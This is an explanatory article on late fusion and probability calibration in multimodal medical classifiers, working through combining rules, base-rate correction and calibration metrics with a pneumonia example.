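# Late fusion and probability calibration in multimodal classifiers

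## What are late fusion and calibration?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and most modern classifiers do this by assigning each category a probability. In medicine the category is often a disease. A *modality* is one kind of input data. *Review of multimodal machine learning approaches in healthcare* (Krones, Marikkar and colleagues, 2025) divides clinical data into four modalities: images, text, time series such as hourly vital signs, and tables such as laboratory results. A *unimodal* model takes one modality as input, and a *multimodal* model takes two or more.

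Late fusion builds a multimodal classifier by training a separate model for each modality and combining the models' predictions, so it is also called decision-level fusion. A classifier is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of all the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of a disease, about 30% have it. Calibration matters in late fusion because combining well-calibrated probabilities can produce poorly calibrated ones.

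A patient arrives at hospital with a cough, and the doctors want to know whether it is pneumonia. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, and the admitting doctor writes a short note on the patient's symptoms, temperature and medical history. One model, trained on X-rays, outputs a probability of pneumonia from the image, and another, trained on notes, outputs a probability from the text. There is good reason to use both, because the X-ray signs of pneumonia are nonspecific, as Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*. The signs probably do mean pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a high white blood cell count, but in a patient without these, a similar picture may come from a partly collapsed lung, fluid in the lungs or even cancer.

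### Where the data come together

Huang and colleagues distinguish three fusion strategies by when the modalities are combined. In early fusion, developers join the inputs into one long list of numbers and train a single model on it. The numbers may be raw data or features extracted by software, a person or an already trained network. For the patient with the cough, the list would contain the numbers describing the X-ray, followed by those describing the note.

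Intermediate fusion, or joint fusion, also combines features, but the networks that produce them (the *encoders*) continue to train. The error between the final prediction and the true diagnosis is sent back through the final classifier into the encoders. The image encoder can therefore learn features that are useful in combination with the note, including ones it would not learn if trained alone.

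In late fusion, the image model and the note model each make a separate prediction, and a rule then combines their probabilities. Of the three late-fusion studies that Huang and colleagues found, one averaged the probabilities, one trained another classifier on them, and one used majority voting.

Some designs sit on the boundary. If a developer feeds the image model's probability into a second model together with the note's features, Huang and colleagues count it as early fusion. They also decline to call a system late fusion when it merges several probabilities from one network, since the probabilities did not come from separate models. Their comparison of the strategies comes down to this:

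| | Early | Intermediate | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it joins | inputs or ready-made features | features from encoders still in training | predictions |
| Can learn interactions between modalities | yes | yes | no |
| Can predict when a modality is missing | no | only with special designs | yes |
| Tends to need a large training set | yes | yes | no |
| Needs several models | sometimes | no | yes |

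Some researchers would fill in the cells differently. In *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data*, Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues (2025) say that intermediate fusion copes well when a modality is missing. Of the 69 medical studies they reviewed, 39 used intermediate fusion, nine early fusion, nine late fusion and eight a hybrid. They selected studies that tackled a modelling difficulty, so the counts describe methods research better than hospital practice.

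### Two meanings of "late fusion"

Many papers use "late fusion" for something other than combining separate predictions. *VHealth-MFusion* (Alsalamah, Althenayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses pneumonia and other respiratory infections from chest X-rays and 632 clinical variables. One network turns the X-ray into a list of features, and another does the same for the clinical data. The system joins the two lists end to end and passes them through further layers to a single classifier, which outputs one set of probabilities. Alsalamah and colleagues call this late fusion because each modality has its own branch until near the end. But neither branch makes a diagnosis, so there are no separate predictions to combine. The system's 97.2% accuracy is evidence about joining features, not about averaging two models' probabilities.

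This second usage has a long history in machine learning. In *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019), a "late-fusion model" is one whose encoders feed their features to a shared classifier. *Modality Competition* (2022) sets out to explain why the best unimodal network often beats a multimodal one "under late-fusion settings". Its finding concerns jointly trained networks, because models trained separately cannot compete in the way the paper analyses. A reader who takes "late fusion" to mean combining predictions could badly misread the paper as evidence against doing so.

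Other authors use different names for the same operation. *MILES* (2025), a paper on balancing how fast modalities learn, uses "joint fusion" for joined features, while *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "early fusion" for joined image and text features. Krones and colleagues define late fusion in their text as merging predictions, but write "predictions or features" in the caption of their diagram. In work on large vision-language models, such as *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), early fusion means mixing images and text from the start of a model's training, and late fusion means joining a separate vision encoder to a text model.

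From here on, *late fusion* means combining the predictions of separate unimodal models. *Feature concatenation* means joining the last-layer features of several encoders under one classifier, even if a paper uses another name for it.

### Why developers choose it, and what they lose

Much of late fusion's appeal is practical. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 labelled X-rays and 20,000 labelled notes, but only 3,000 patients with both. Basic early fusion can train only on those 3,000 patients. Late fusion can train the image model on all the X-rays and the note model on all the notes, and needs the overlap only to choose and test the combining rule. Each model also has fewer inputs, which matters in small datasets, where a model with very many inputs tends to memorise chance patterns in the training cases. Late fusion also prevents a modality with thousands of input numbers from overwhelming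 one with a handful, a problem Huang and colleagues raise for joined inputs.

Separate models can also be replaced individually. If the hospital buys a new scanner, its engineers can retrain the image model and leave the note model alone, though a combining rule tuned to the old image model's probabilities may not suit the new one's. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, adds that such systems are easier to audit. An auditor can look up what each model predicted for a patient before the predictions were merged.

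Late fusion can also work when an input is missing. If the patient has no X-ray yet, an average or a vote can still use whatever predictions exist. Alfattni writes, more cautiously than most, that late fusion "can sometimes tolerate" an absent modality, and the caution is fair. If only one of two models produces a prediction, the average is just that prediction, and a combining model trained on pairs of predictions has no ready way to handle a single one.

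Late fusion loses interactions, meaning cases where one input changes how a doctor should read another. Suppose the X-ray shows a dense patch at the base of the left lung, and the note mentions an operation at that spot a month ago. The image model outputs 0.8. The note reports no fever and little else to suggest infection, so the note model outputs 0.2. A second patient has the same kind of patch and a note that describes only a mild cough, and the models again output 0.8 and 0.2. A doctor who read both files would attribute the first patient's patch to the surgery and worry about the second patient. Any rule that combines only the two probabilities must give both patients the same answer, because the detail that distinguishes them was lost when each model reduced its input to one probability.

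Late fusion can still use a fever as extra evidence, since the fever raises the note model's probability and therefore the combined one, but it cannot let the note change how the patch is interpreted. Huang and colleagues accordingly recommend late fusion where the modalities inform the prediction separately. They give brain scans and scores on a short memory-and-thinking test as a suitable pair, calling the two largely independent. That description is loose, because both worsen as dementia advances, but the argument requires only that neither should change how a clinician reads the other.

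### Probabilities, odds and base rates

A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Neural network classifiers usually compute a logit first and convert it to a probability in the last step, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.8 has a logit of about 1.39, and 0.2 has a logit of about −1.39. The same change in probability changes the logit more when the probability is near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.36 to the logit, while moving from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 2.40. So it matters whether a combining rule works on probabilities or logits.

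The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases in a population that have the condition. It enters every honest probability through Bayes' theorem, which in logit form is a sum:

logit(probability given the evidence) = logit(base rate) + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in patients with the disease than in patients without it. For example, an X-ray finding might have a likelihood ratio of 4 for pneumonia. In a clinic where 10% of coughing patients have pneumonia, the finding raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. On a ward where 40% have it, the finding raises the odds from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of 73%. This is one reason why models perform worse in new settings. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, that an algorithm developed where a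 disease is common may systematically overestimate the risk where it is rarer.

### Discrimination and calibration

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to rank patients, for example by tending to give higher scores to those with pneumonia than to those without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, describe the AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A related measure, the AUPRC, is the area under a curve that plots the share of flagged patients who are ill against the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Random scores give an AUPRC close to the base rate, so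 a value that looks poor may be respectable for a rare disease.

In a study close to the running example, *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, Shahid and Iqbal (2026) trained models on chest X-rays and on the clinical indication, the short text in which a doctor gives the reason for ordering the image. The AUROC, averaged over the predicted findings, was 0.643 for one image, 0.694 for two, 0.749 for the indication alone and 0.780 for two images plus the indication. They excluded the radiologist's report from these models because it was written after the image was read and was the source of the diagnostic labels, so a model with access to it would be copying the answer. The same reasoning applies to any clinical note.

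*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and a model can have good discrimination without it. For example, if a model's probabilities are exactly right for thirty patients in three groups of ten, halving every probability leaves the ranking of the patients unchanged but makes the probabilities too low.

| Group | Patients with pneumonia | Original prediction | Halved prediction |
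|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

After halving, group A still ranks above B, and B above C. The AUROC stays at 0.82 because it depends only on which of two patients scores higher. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves more generally that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. But the probabilities are now wrong for all three groups. The model predicts an average of 6.5 pneumonia cases among the thirty patients, and 13 have it. If the hospital treats everyone above 50%, the original model selects group A, where eight of ten patients are ill, while the halved model selects nobody.

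Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar case with real models, a validation of two British tools for predicting ten-year heart risk on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011.

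Halving produces a uniform underestimate. Two other faults are overconfidence and underconfidence. An *overconfident* model gives probabilities that are too extreme, such as 95% for a group in which 80% are ill and 5% for one in which 20% are. An *underconfident* model gives probabilities that are too close to the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues attribute overconfidence in many models to overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data learns random noise along with the real pattern.

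A model can also be calibrated without discriminating. One that gave each of the thirty patients 43%, the base rate in the group, would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. Chen and colleagues constructed perfectly calibrated classifiers whose AUROC can take any value from 0.5 to 1. They also showed that an older proof of a trade-off between calibration and discrimination, which limited a perfectly calibrated model to an AUROC of 0.83, assumed that predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which real predictions need not be. Because an increasing transformation doesn't change how a model ranks patients, developers can train the model to discriminate and then correct its probabilities on separate data, a step known as post-hoc calibration.

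Calibration applies to groups of patients, and the group depends on the model's input. Suppose the image model gives the patient with the cough a 30% probability of pneumonia and the note model gives 70%. Both can be perfectly calibrated if 30% of patients with X-rays like this one have pneumonia and 70% of patients with notes like this one do. The doctor wants the probability for patients with both this kind of X-ray and this kind of note. Neither model has estimated that, so late fusion has to estimate it from the other two probabilities.

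## How can the predictions of separate models be combined?

The product rule, averaging, the maximum, majority voting and stacking all combine several predictions into one. They rely on different assumptions about the models and about how the modalities relate. In the formulas below, p₁ is the image model's probability of pneumonia, p₂ is the note model's and π is the base rate. Until the last part of the section, both models are calibrated and come from the hospital that uses them, so they share one base rate.

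### The product rule

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of pneumonia for a patient with both an X-ray, x₁, and a note, x₂, in the form of odds:

odds(pneumonia given x₁ and x₂) = prior odds × P(x₁, x₂ | pneumonia) / P(x₁, x₂ | no pneumonia)

The prior odds are π/(1 − π). The fraction is the likelihood ratio of the two inputs taken together, and neither model can supply it, because neither has seen both inputs. The product rule gets round this by assuming that the modalities are independent given the class. Among patients with pneumonia, the X-ray must carry no information about what the note contains, and the same must hold among patients without it. The joint likelihood ratio then splits into one ratio for each modality:

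fused odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

The models do supply these separate ratios, indirectly. By the same theorem, the image model's odds equal the prior odds times LR₁, so LR₁ is the image model's odds divided by the prior odds. Substituting this and the matching expression for the note model gives the rule:

fused odds = (image odds × note odds) / prior odds

In logits, this is logit(p) = logit(p₁) + logit(p₂) − logit(π). Subtracting logit(π) avoids counting the base rate π twice, since each model's prediction already includes it.

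*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) derives the rule for any number of classes and models. With M models, the rule multiplies their probabilities for a class and divides the product by that class's base rate raised to the power M − 1. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same derivation to merge the outputs of colour and thermal cameras. It points out that summing logits without the division counts the base rate more than once, and that the error grows with the number of modalities.

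### Two predictions of 40%

Suppose 10% of coughing patients have pneumonia, and both models give one of these patients a 40% probability of having it. The prior odds are 1/9 and each model's odds are 2/3, so the product rule gives odds of (2/3 × 2/3) / (1/9) = 4, or a probability of 80%.

If a developer multiplies the two probabilities and rescales them without accounting for the base rate, the result is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. This is lower than either model's prediction of 40%, even though each model's evidence quadrupled the patient's probability of pneumonia from the base rate of 10%. Leaving out the base rate amounts to assuming that it is 50%, which makes a prediction of 40% count as evidence against pneumonia. Averaging the two predictions gives 40%.

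Neither prediction contains the information needed to choose between 80% and 40%. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 coughing patients have pneumonia. A dense patch appears on the X-rays of 60 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 90 of the 900 without it, so 40% of the patients with a patch (60 of 150) have pneumonia. A certain phrase appears in the notes of 60 patients with pneumonia and 90 without it, so it also indicates a 40% chance of pneumonia.

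If the phrase is "high fever", and fever and patch are independent both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, 45 patients have both, and 36 of them (80%) have pneumonia. If the phrase is instead the doctor's description of the patch on the X-ray, the same 150 patients have the patch and the phrase, and 60 of them have pneumonia. The right answer is then 40%, because the second model adds no information to the first.

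Other overlaps give different probabilities. If the patch and the phrase occur together in as few ill patients as possible (20) and as many of the others as possible (90), the probability of pneumonia is 18%. If they occur together only in patients with pneumonia, it is 100%. In all these hospitals, both models are perfectly calibrated and output 40%, so any rule that uses only p₁, p₂ and π gives the same result. To find the right probability, developers also need to know how the modalities depend on each other, which they can learn only from patients who have both or from knowledge of how the data arose.

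### Averaging probabilities or logits

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of probabilities, and the *logarithmic pool* is a weighted average of logits. With a weight w between 0 and 1, they are:

linear pool: p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂

logarithmic pool: logit(p) = w·logit(p₁) + (1 − w)·logit(p₂)

Both return 40% when two models each predict 40%, and their results always stay within the range of the two predictions. They therefore suit models that repeat the same information, while the product rule suits models that each add new information.

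There is a good argument for averaging when several models use the same input, because each estimates the same probability with its own errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Kittler and colleagues distinguish this case from models with different inputs, which estimate different probabilities. To justify adding those probabilities, they assumed both independence and that every prediction lies close to the base rate π. If p₁ = π(1 + d₁) and p₂ = π(1 + d₂), with d₁ and d₂ small, multiplying out the product rule and dropping the tiny term d₁d₂ gives p₁ + p₂ − π.

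Kittler and colleagues call this the sum rule. When all classes have the same base rate, it picks the same class as the average, so people often use the two names interchangeably. Their probabilities are quite different, though. At a base rate of 10%, the sum rule turns two predictions of 40% into 70%, close to the product rule's 80%, but it turns two predictions of 80% into 150%. Kittler and colleagues concede that the assumption behind the rule will be unrealistic in most applications.

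The table compares the rules at a base rate of 10%, with equal weights in the pools.

| Rule | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Product without the base rate | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Product with the base rate | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Sum rule, p₁ + p₂ − π | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Higher of the two | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

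Both predictions in the middle column are evidence for pneumonia, even the 20%, because only 10% of patients are ill. The product rule therefore raises the other model's 80% to 90%.

With two models and a yes-or-no decision at 50%, the linear and logarithmic pools always give the same decision. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved this for arithmetic and geometric means in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*. The average exceeds 50% when p₁ + p₂ is above 1. This is the same as p₁ being above 1 − p₂, which is exactly when the two logits add up to more than zero and the logarithmic pool also exceeds 50%. Medical decisions rarely use a threshold of 50%, though. If doctors treat everyone above 20%, the patient in the last column gets treatment under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic pool.

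### How estimation errors affect the rules

Real models only estimate probabilities, and an error can change a product far more than a sum. Kittler and colleagues showed that if the correct probabilities for a class are p₁ and p₂ and the two models' errors are e₁ and e₂, the product changes by a factor of roughly 1 + e₁/p₁ + e₂/p₂, while the sum changes by a factor of 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/(p₁ + p₂). Suppose the correct values are 0.80 and 0.05, and the second model outputs 0.01 instead of 0.05. The product falls by 80% and the sum by about 5%.

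The main experiment used 2,213 handwritten digits from US mail envelopes. Four classifiers, each using a different description of the image, correctly identified between 90.85% and 94.77% of the digits. Averaging their probabilities raised this to 98.05%, and taking the median gave 98.19%. The product rule gave 84.69%, worse than any of the four classifiers alone.

The product rule failed because some classifiers gave the correct digit a probability of zero. For one image of a 0, the four classifiers gave the correct digit probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.00. The average is 0.74, but the product is zero, so the product rule rejected the correct digit even though three classifiers strongly favored it. A floor of 0.01 under every probability would have let the product rule classify this image correctly. Poor calibration is partly responsible, since a classifier that gives the correct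 answer a probability of 0.00 is badly overconfident.

In a second experiment, Kittler and colleagues verified people's identities from their faces, profiles and voices. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to reject genuine people as often as it accepts impostors, was 0.7% for the sum rule and 1.4% for both the product rule and the voice model alone. This is weak evidence that the sum rule is better, because the test included only 37 genuine identity claims.

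The sensitivity analysis explains why averaging tolerates input errors, but it doesn't show that the average is correct. It compares each rule's result with what that rule would give without errors. For two independent predictions of 40%, the error-free average is 40% even when the correct combined probability is 80%. Both experiments also scored decisions, not probabilities.

Averaging does not always give the best decisions either. In *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) found that the product was best for combining linear classifiers and the median was best for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Zeros probably explain the nearest-neighbour result too, because a nearest-neighbour classifier bases its probabilities on the classes of the few most similar training cases and gives zero to any class not among them.

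### Maximum and majority vote

The maximum rule scores each class by the highest probability any model gives it, then picks the class with the highest score. In effect it follows the most confident model, so it gives overconfident models more influence. In the identity experiment, its equal error rate was 12.2%, the same as that of the weakest model, the frontal-face model. For a single disease, developers may use a simpler version that reports the highest probability of disease from any model, so it raises an alarm whenever at least one model does.

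The maximum does well when each modality is sometimes blind. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested rules for spotting pedestrians with a colour camera, which works poorly at night, and a thermal camera, which works poorly by day. They measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several rates of false alarm, so lower is better:

| Method | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 18.67% |
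| Thermal camera alone | 18.99% |
| Average of the two | 19.53% |
| Maximum | 10.78% |
| Product rule | 8.62% |

Averaging did worse than either camera on its own. A detection program has to rank people seen by one camera against people seen by both. In an example from the paper, one camera detects a person with a confidence of 0.85, and both cameras detect another person, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70. Averaging gives the second person 0.75, which is lower than the first person's score even though two cameras detected them. The product rule gives 0.90. This version of the rule assumed equal base rates for all classes, which Chen, Shi and colleagues found worked nearly as well as using the real ones. However, miss rates depend on the order of the scores, so the result is not evidence that detections with a fused score of 0.90 are correct 90% of the time.

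On a second benchmark, all three models received the thermal image. Averaging their predictions scored 82.65, taking the maximum scored 83.14 and the product rule scored 83.27 (higher is better). Models that share an input probably miss the same objects, so there are fewer detections from only one model to rank against detections from several.

A majority vote counts each model's preferred class and ignores how confident the model is. It needs at least three models to avoid ties, and it works best when they are about equally good. On the postal digits it reached 97.96%, almost as high as averaging the predictions. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, found cases where it fails badly, such as a vowel-recognition task on which their three classifiers had error rates of 2.6%, 22.7% and 51.0%. The two weak classifiers could outvote the strong one, and the vote had an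 error rate of 13.0%. Voting also ignores evidence that falls below a model's threshold. If two models each predict a 40% chance of pneumonia, both vote against it, even where the true probability is 80%.

### Stacking

The logarithmic pool and the product rule are both special cases of one formula:

logit(p) = a + b₁·logit(p₁) + b₂·logit(p₂)

The logarithmic pool sets a to zero and makes b₁ and b₂ add up to 1. The product rule sets both b₁ and b₂ to 1 and a to −logit(π). *Stacking* by logistic regression fits all three numbers to patients who have both modalities and a known diagnosis. This learns the dependence that the fixed rules assume.

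A simple case shows how the fitted weights reflect dependence between the models. Suppose both models are equally informative, and the logarithms of their likelihood ratios follow bell curves of the same width in ill and healthy patients, with a correlation of r within each group. Then b₁ and b₂ should both be 1/(1 + r). Independent models (r = 0) get a weight of 1 each, as in the product rule, and duplicates (r = 1) get 1/2 each, as in the logarithmic pool. At r = 0.5 the weights are 2/3, and two predictions of 40% at a base rate of 10% combine to 55%.

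Developers must fit the stacker on predictions for patients who were not in the unimodal models' training data. Suppose the note model has memorised much of its training set and the image model has memorised less. On the training patients, the note model outputs 0.99 for nearly everyone who is ill and 0.01 for nearly everyone who is not, while the image model makes ordinary mistakes. A stacker fitted to these predictions would give almost all the weight to the note model. On new patients, the note model would make ordinary mistakes too, perhaps more than the image model, and the stacker would repeat them.

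Cross-validation avoids this without wasting data. Ting and Witten split their training cases into ten parts, trained each model on nine of them and recorded its predictions for the tenth, then repeated this until they had predictions for every part. Each prediction therefore came from a model that had not been trained on that case. They trained the stacker on these predictions, then retrained the original models on all the cases for actual use.

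Scikit-learn's *StackingClassifier*, a widely used Python tool, follows the same procedure with five parts and uses logistic regression as its default stacker. It also accepts models that are already trained, but its documentation warns of a "very high risk of overfitting" if the stacker learns from the same data they did. By default, it gives the stacker probabilities rather than logits when both are available, so the stacker cannot reproduce the product rule exactly. It also splits the data by case, so in medical datasets two X-rays of one patient can land in different parts unless the developer supplies a split by patient.

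In the hospital with 100,000 X-rays, 20,000 notes and 3,000 patients with both, the developers can more simply train both unimodal models without those 3,000 patients, then fit the stacker on some of them and test it on the rest.

A stacker's performance depends on its inputs and its complexity. Ting and Witten compared four kinds of stacker with the best single model chosen by cross-validation on ten datasets. A linear model given the members' probabilities had a lower error rate on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. The same linear model given only the predicted classes did better on five and worse on two. A decision tree given the probabilities did worse on seven. They combined different algorithms trained on the same data, not different modalities, and used least-squares rather than logistic regression. A simple stacker is probably still preferable for multimodal classifiers because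 it has fewer ways to fit noise.

*Scalable and Loosely-Coupled Multimodal Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Subtyping* (Amer, Suliman and colleagues, 2025) used the formula above with a separate weight for each model and cancer subtype. It combined the predictions of four models for 977 patients. One model used gene copy numbers, one used clinical records and two used tissue slides. The fitted weights reached an accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 76.9% for a plain average, which is a difference of about twelve patients. The AUROC was 0.915 for both. Fitting the weights may gain very little when the models are about equally strong, as these were.

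### Picking a weight on validation data

Many developers tune a single weight, w, instead of fitting a stacker. They train the unimodal models, compute the linear pool on separate validation cases for a few values of w, and keep the value that scores best. They then use that value unchanged on the test cases.

Biney and Aboah (2026), in *Ampe-DB*, combined the predictions of two models on clips of ampe, a Ghanaian game in which two players jump and each put out a leg. One model used the video and the other used the positions of the players' joints. Biney and Aboah tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the video model and chose the one with the highest F1 score averaged over the classes. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms.

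The method failed badly for some new players. One task was to tell whether the two players had put out the same leg or different ones. For one player whom Biney and Aboah had kept out of both training and validation, the joint model scored about 0.92 and the video model about 0.35. Yet in all three training runs, the weight chosen on the validation data was 1, which meant using the video model alone. The video model scored 0.026 to 0.039 higher than the joint model in validation, but 0.54 to 0.61 lower on the new player. Averaged over eight such players, the fused model scored 0.575 and the joint model alone 0.675.

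A small advantage on validation data is weak grounds for discarding a modality, particularly if the validation patients resemble the training patients more than future ones will. Keeping w near one half unless the evidence against it is strong reduces the risk of discarding one wrongly, as does trying fewer options. Tortora, Cordelli and colleagues (2022), in *RadioPathomics*, compared eight fixed rules for predicting how lung tumours would respond to treatment, but they had only 33 patients, 11 of whom had the response being predicted. The ranking of eight rules can easily depend on one or two patients in a sample that small.

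The F1 score depends only on the final class, so it can be equally high for a weight that gives good probabilities and one that just puts them on the right side of the threshold. A developer who plans to show the probability to a doctor should choose w with a score that compares the probability with the outcome, such as the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the two.

### Models trained at different base rates

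Late fusion lets each model learn from its own cohort, and the cohorts may have different base rates. Suppose a team trained the image model on a research collection in which half the patients had pneumonia, and the note model on ward records in which a quarter did. The team now wants to use both in a clinic where the base rate is 10%.

A patient's X-ray and note each have a likelihood ratio of 6. Models trained in the clinic would output 40% for each, as before. But the image model starts from a prior of 50% and outputs 86%, and the note model starts from a prior of 25% and outputs 67%. Averaging the two gives 76%. The product rule with the clinic's base rate gives 99%, because it removes a prior of 10% instead of the models' own priors. If the X-ray and note are conditionally independent given the diagnosis, the correct probability is still 80%.

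The remedy is to correct each model before combining:

corrected odds = model's odds × (clinic's prior odds / training cohort's prior odds)

For the image model this is 6 × (1/9) / 1 = 2/3, and for the note model 2 × (1/9) / (1/3) = 2/3. Both corrected predictions are 40%, and any of the combining rules can now use them. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the version for many classes, in which one multiplies each class's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the product rule, one can do everything in a single step, where π₁ and π₂ are the training base rates:

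logit(p) = logit(π) + [logit(p₁) − logit(π₁)] + [logit(p₂) − logit(π₂)]

The base rate in a model's training can differ from the one in its cohort because developers often adjust training to stop the model from neglecting a rare class. They may repeat that class's cases, as Amer and colleagues did for their gene model, or give errors on it more weight, as Biney and Aboah did for both of their models. A two-class model trained with fully balanced classes behaves as if the base rate were 50%, so 50% is the base rate to use in the formula.

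Stacking can hide differences in base rates. If the team fits the stacker on patients from the clinic, the constant a absorbs any fixed difference, so the team doesn't need to know the rates. If the clinic's base rate later changes, for example during a flu season, the team must correct the fused odds as it would a single model's.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of ill and healthy patients differ, and that each group looks the same in both places. This assumption often fails for research collections. If the healthy half consisted of volunteers without a cough, the image model never learned to tell pneumonia from the other conditions that bring coughing patients to a clinic, and adjusting its odds cannot fix that.

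When the clinic's base rate is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from a batch of unlabelled patients. They start with the training base rate, correct every prediction using the current estimate, take the average of the corrected predictions as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing. They trained a neural network on artificial data with equal classes and tested it on sets in which 10% of cases were positive. The method estimated 14.7% on average and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they supplied the true base rate. It works only if the predictions were reasonably accurate at the training base rate. If the new class proportions are known, a related method in *Shift Happens* adjusts all the predictions until their average matches those proportions.

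Late fusion allows a check that isn't possible with a single model. The image model and the note model can each estimate the clinic's base rate from the same patients, and the two estimates should roughly agree. If one is 10% and the other is 30%, the clinic's patients differ from at least one model's training cohort in more than the base rate.

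## How is calibration measured and corrected?

Nobody can check a single prediction of 30%, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. Developers have to group patients with similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who had pneumonia.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A *reliability diagram* compares predicted risk with the observed share of ill patients. Developers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and draw one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the model overestimates risk. An overconfident model's points form a line flatter than the diagonal. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes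 that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point based on four patients can look as reliable as one based on four hundred.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b, n is the total, p_b is the bin's average prediction and o_b is its observed share of ill patients. In the earlier example of thirty patients, the original predictions of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10 match the observed shares, so the ECE is 0. Halving every prediction creates gaps of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, which raise the ECE to 0.217.

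Guo and colleagues, like much of the literature on neural networks, use a different version of ECE, which compares the model's confidence in its predicted class with how often that class is correct. Suppose a model gives half the patients a 30% risk of a disease, and 20% of them have it, and gives the other half a 70% risk, and 60% of them have it. The model overestimates the risk by ten percentage points in both halves. But its confidence in the predicted class is 70% for every patient, and that class is correct for 80% of the first half and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. The confidence version of ECE is therefore zero. For a single disease, the version based on the probability of disease is more useful. ECE computed within one true class is a third quantity.

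The result also depends on how the bins are chosen. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while equal-frequency bins hold equal numbers of patients. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have predictions below 10%, as might happen with a rare disease. With ten equal-width bins, the first holds 950 patients and the remaining nine hold the other 50. With ten equal-frequency bins, each holds 100 patients, but the top one may combine patients with predictions of 8% and 90%.

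Pooling predictions into bins can hide calibration errors. If a model gives one group of patients a 62% probability of illness and an equally large group 68%, but 75% of the first group and 55% of the second are ill, a bin from 60% to 70% containing only these patients has an average prediction of 65% and an observed rate of 65%. The bin's calibration gap is zero, although the predictions for each group are off by 13 points.

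### Estimating ECE from small samples

Cancellation within bins lowers ECE, but sampling error raises it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten patients a 40% probability of illness, the number who are ill will often be three or five instead of four, and the observed share will differ from 40% by an average of 12 percentage points. The average gap is about 4 points with 100 patients in the bin and about 1 point with 1,000. ECE counts all these gaps as miscalibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate therefore has to allow for both sampling error and cancellation within bins.

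ECE's dependence on sample size is a particular problem for late fusion, because the full combination can be tested only on patients with every modality. A hospital might measure its image model's ECE on 20,000 patients and its fused model's on 1,000, and the fused model would tend to have a higher ECE even if it were equally well calibrated. A fair comparison uses the same patients and the same bins for both models.

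In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this bias using the predictions of 176 real two-class models, with test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. They drew artificial outcomes from known probabilities, so they knew each model's true calibration error. Most methods that fit and measure on the same cases, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the draws. The median true error was only 0.012, so many of the models were nearly calibrated, and noise matters most for such models.

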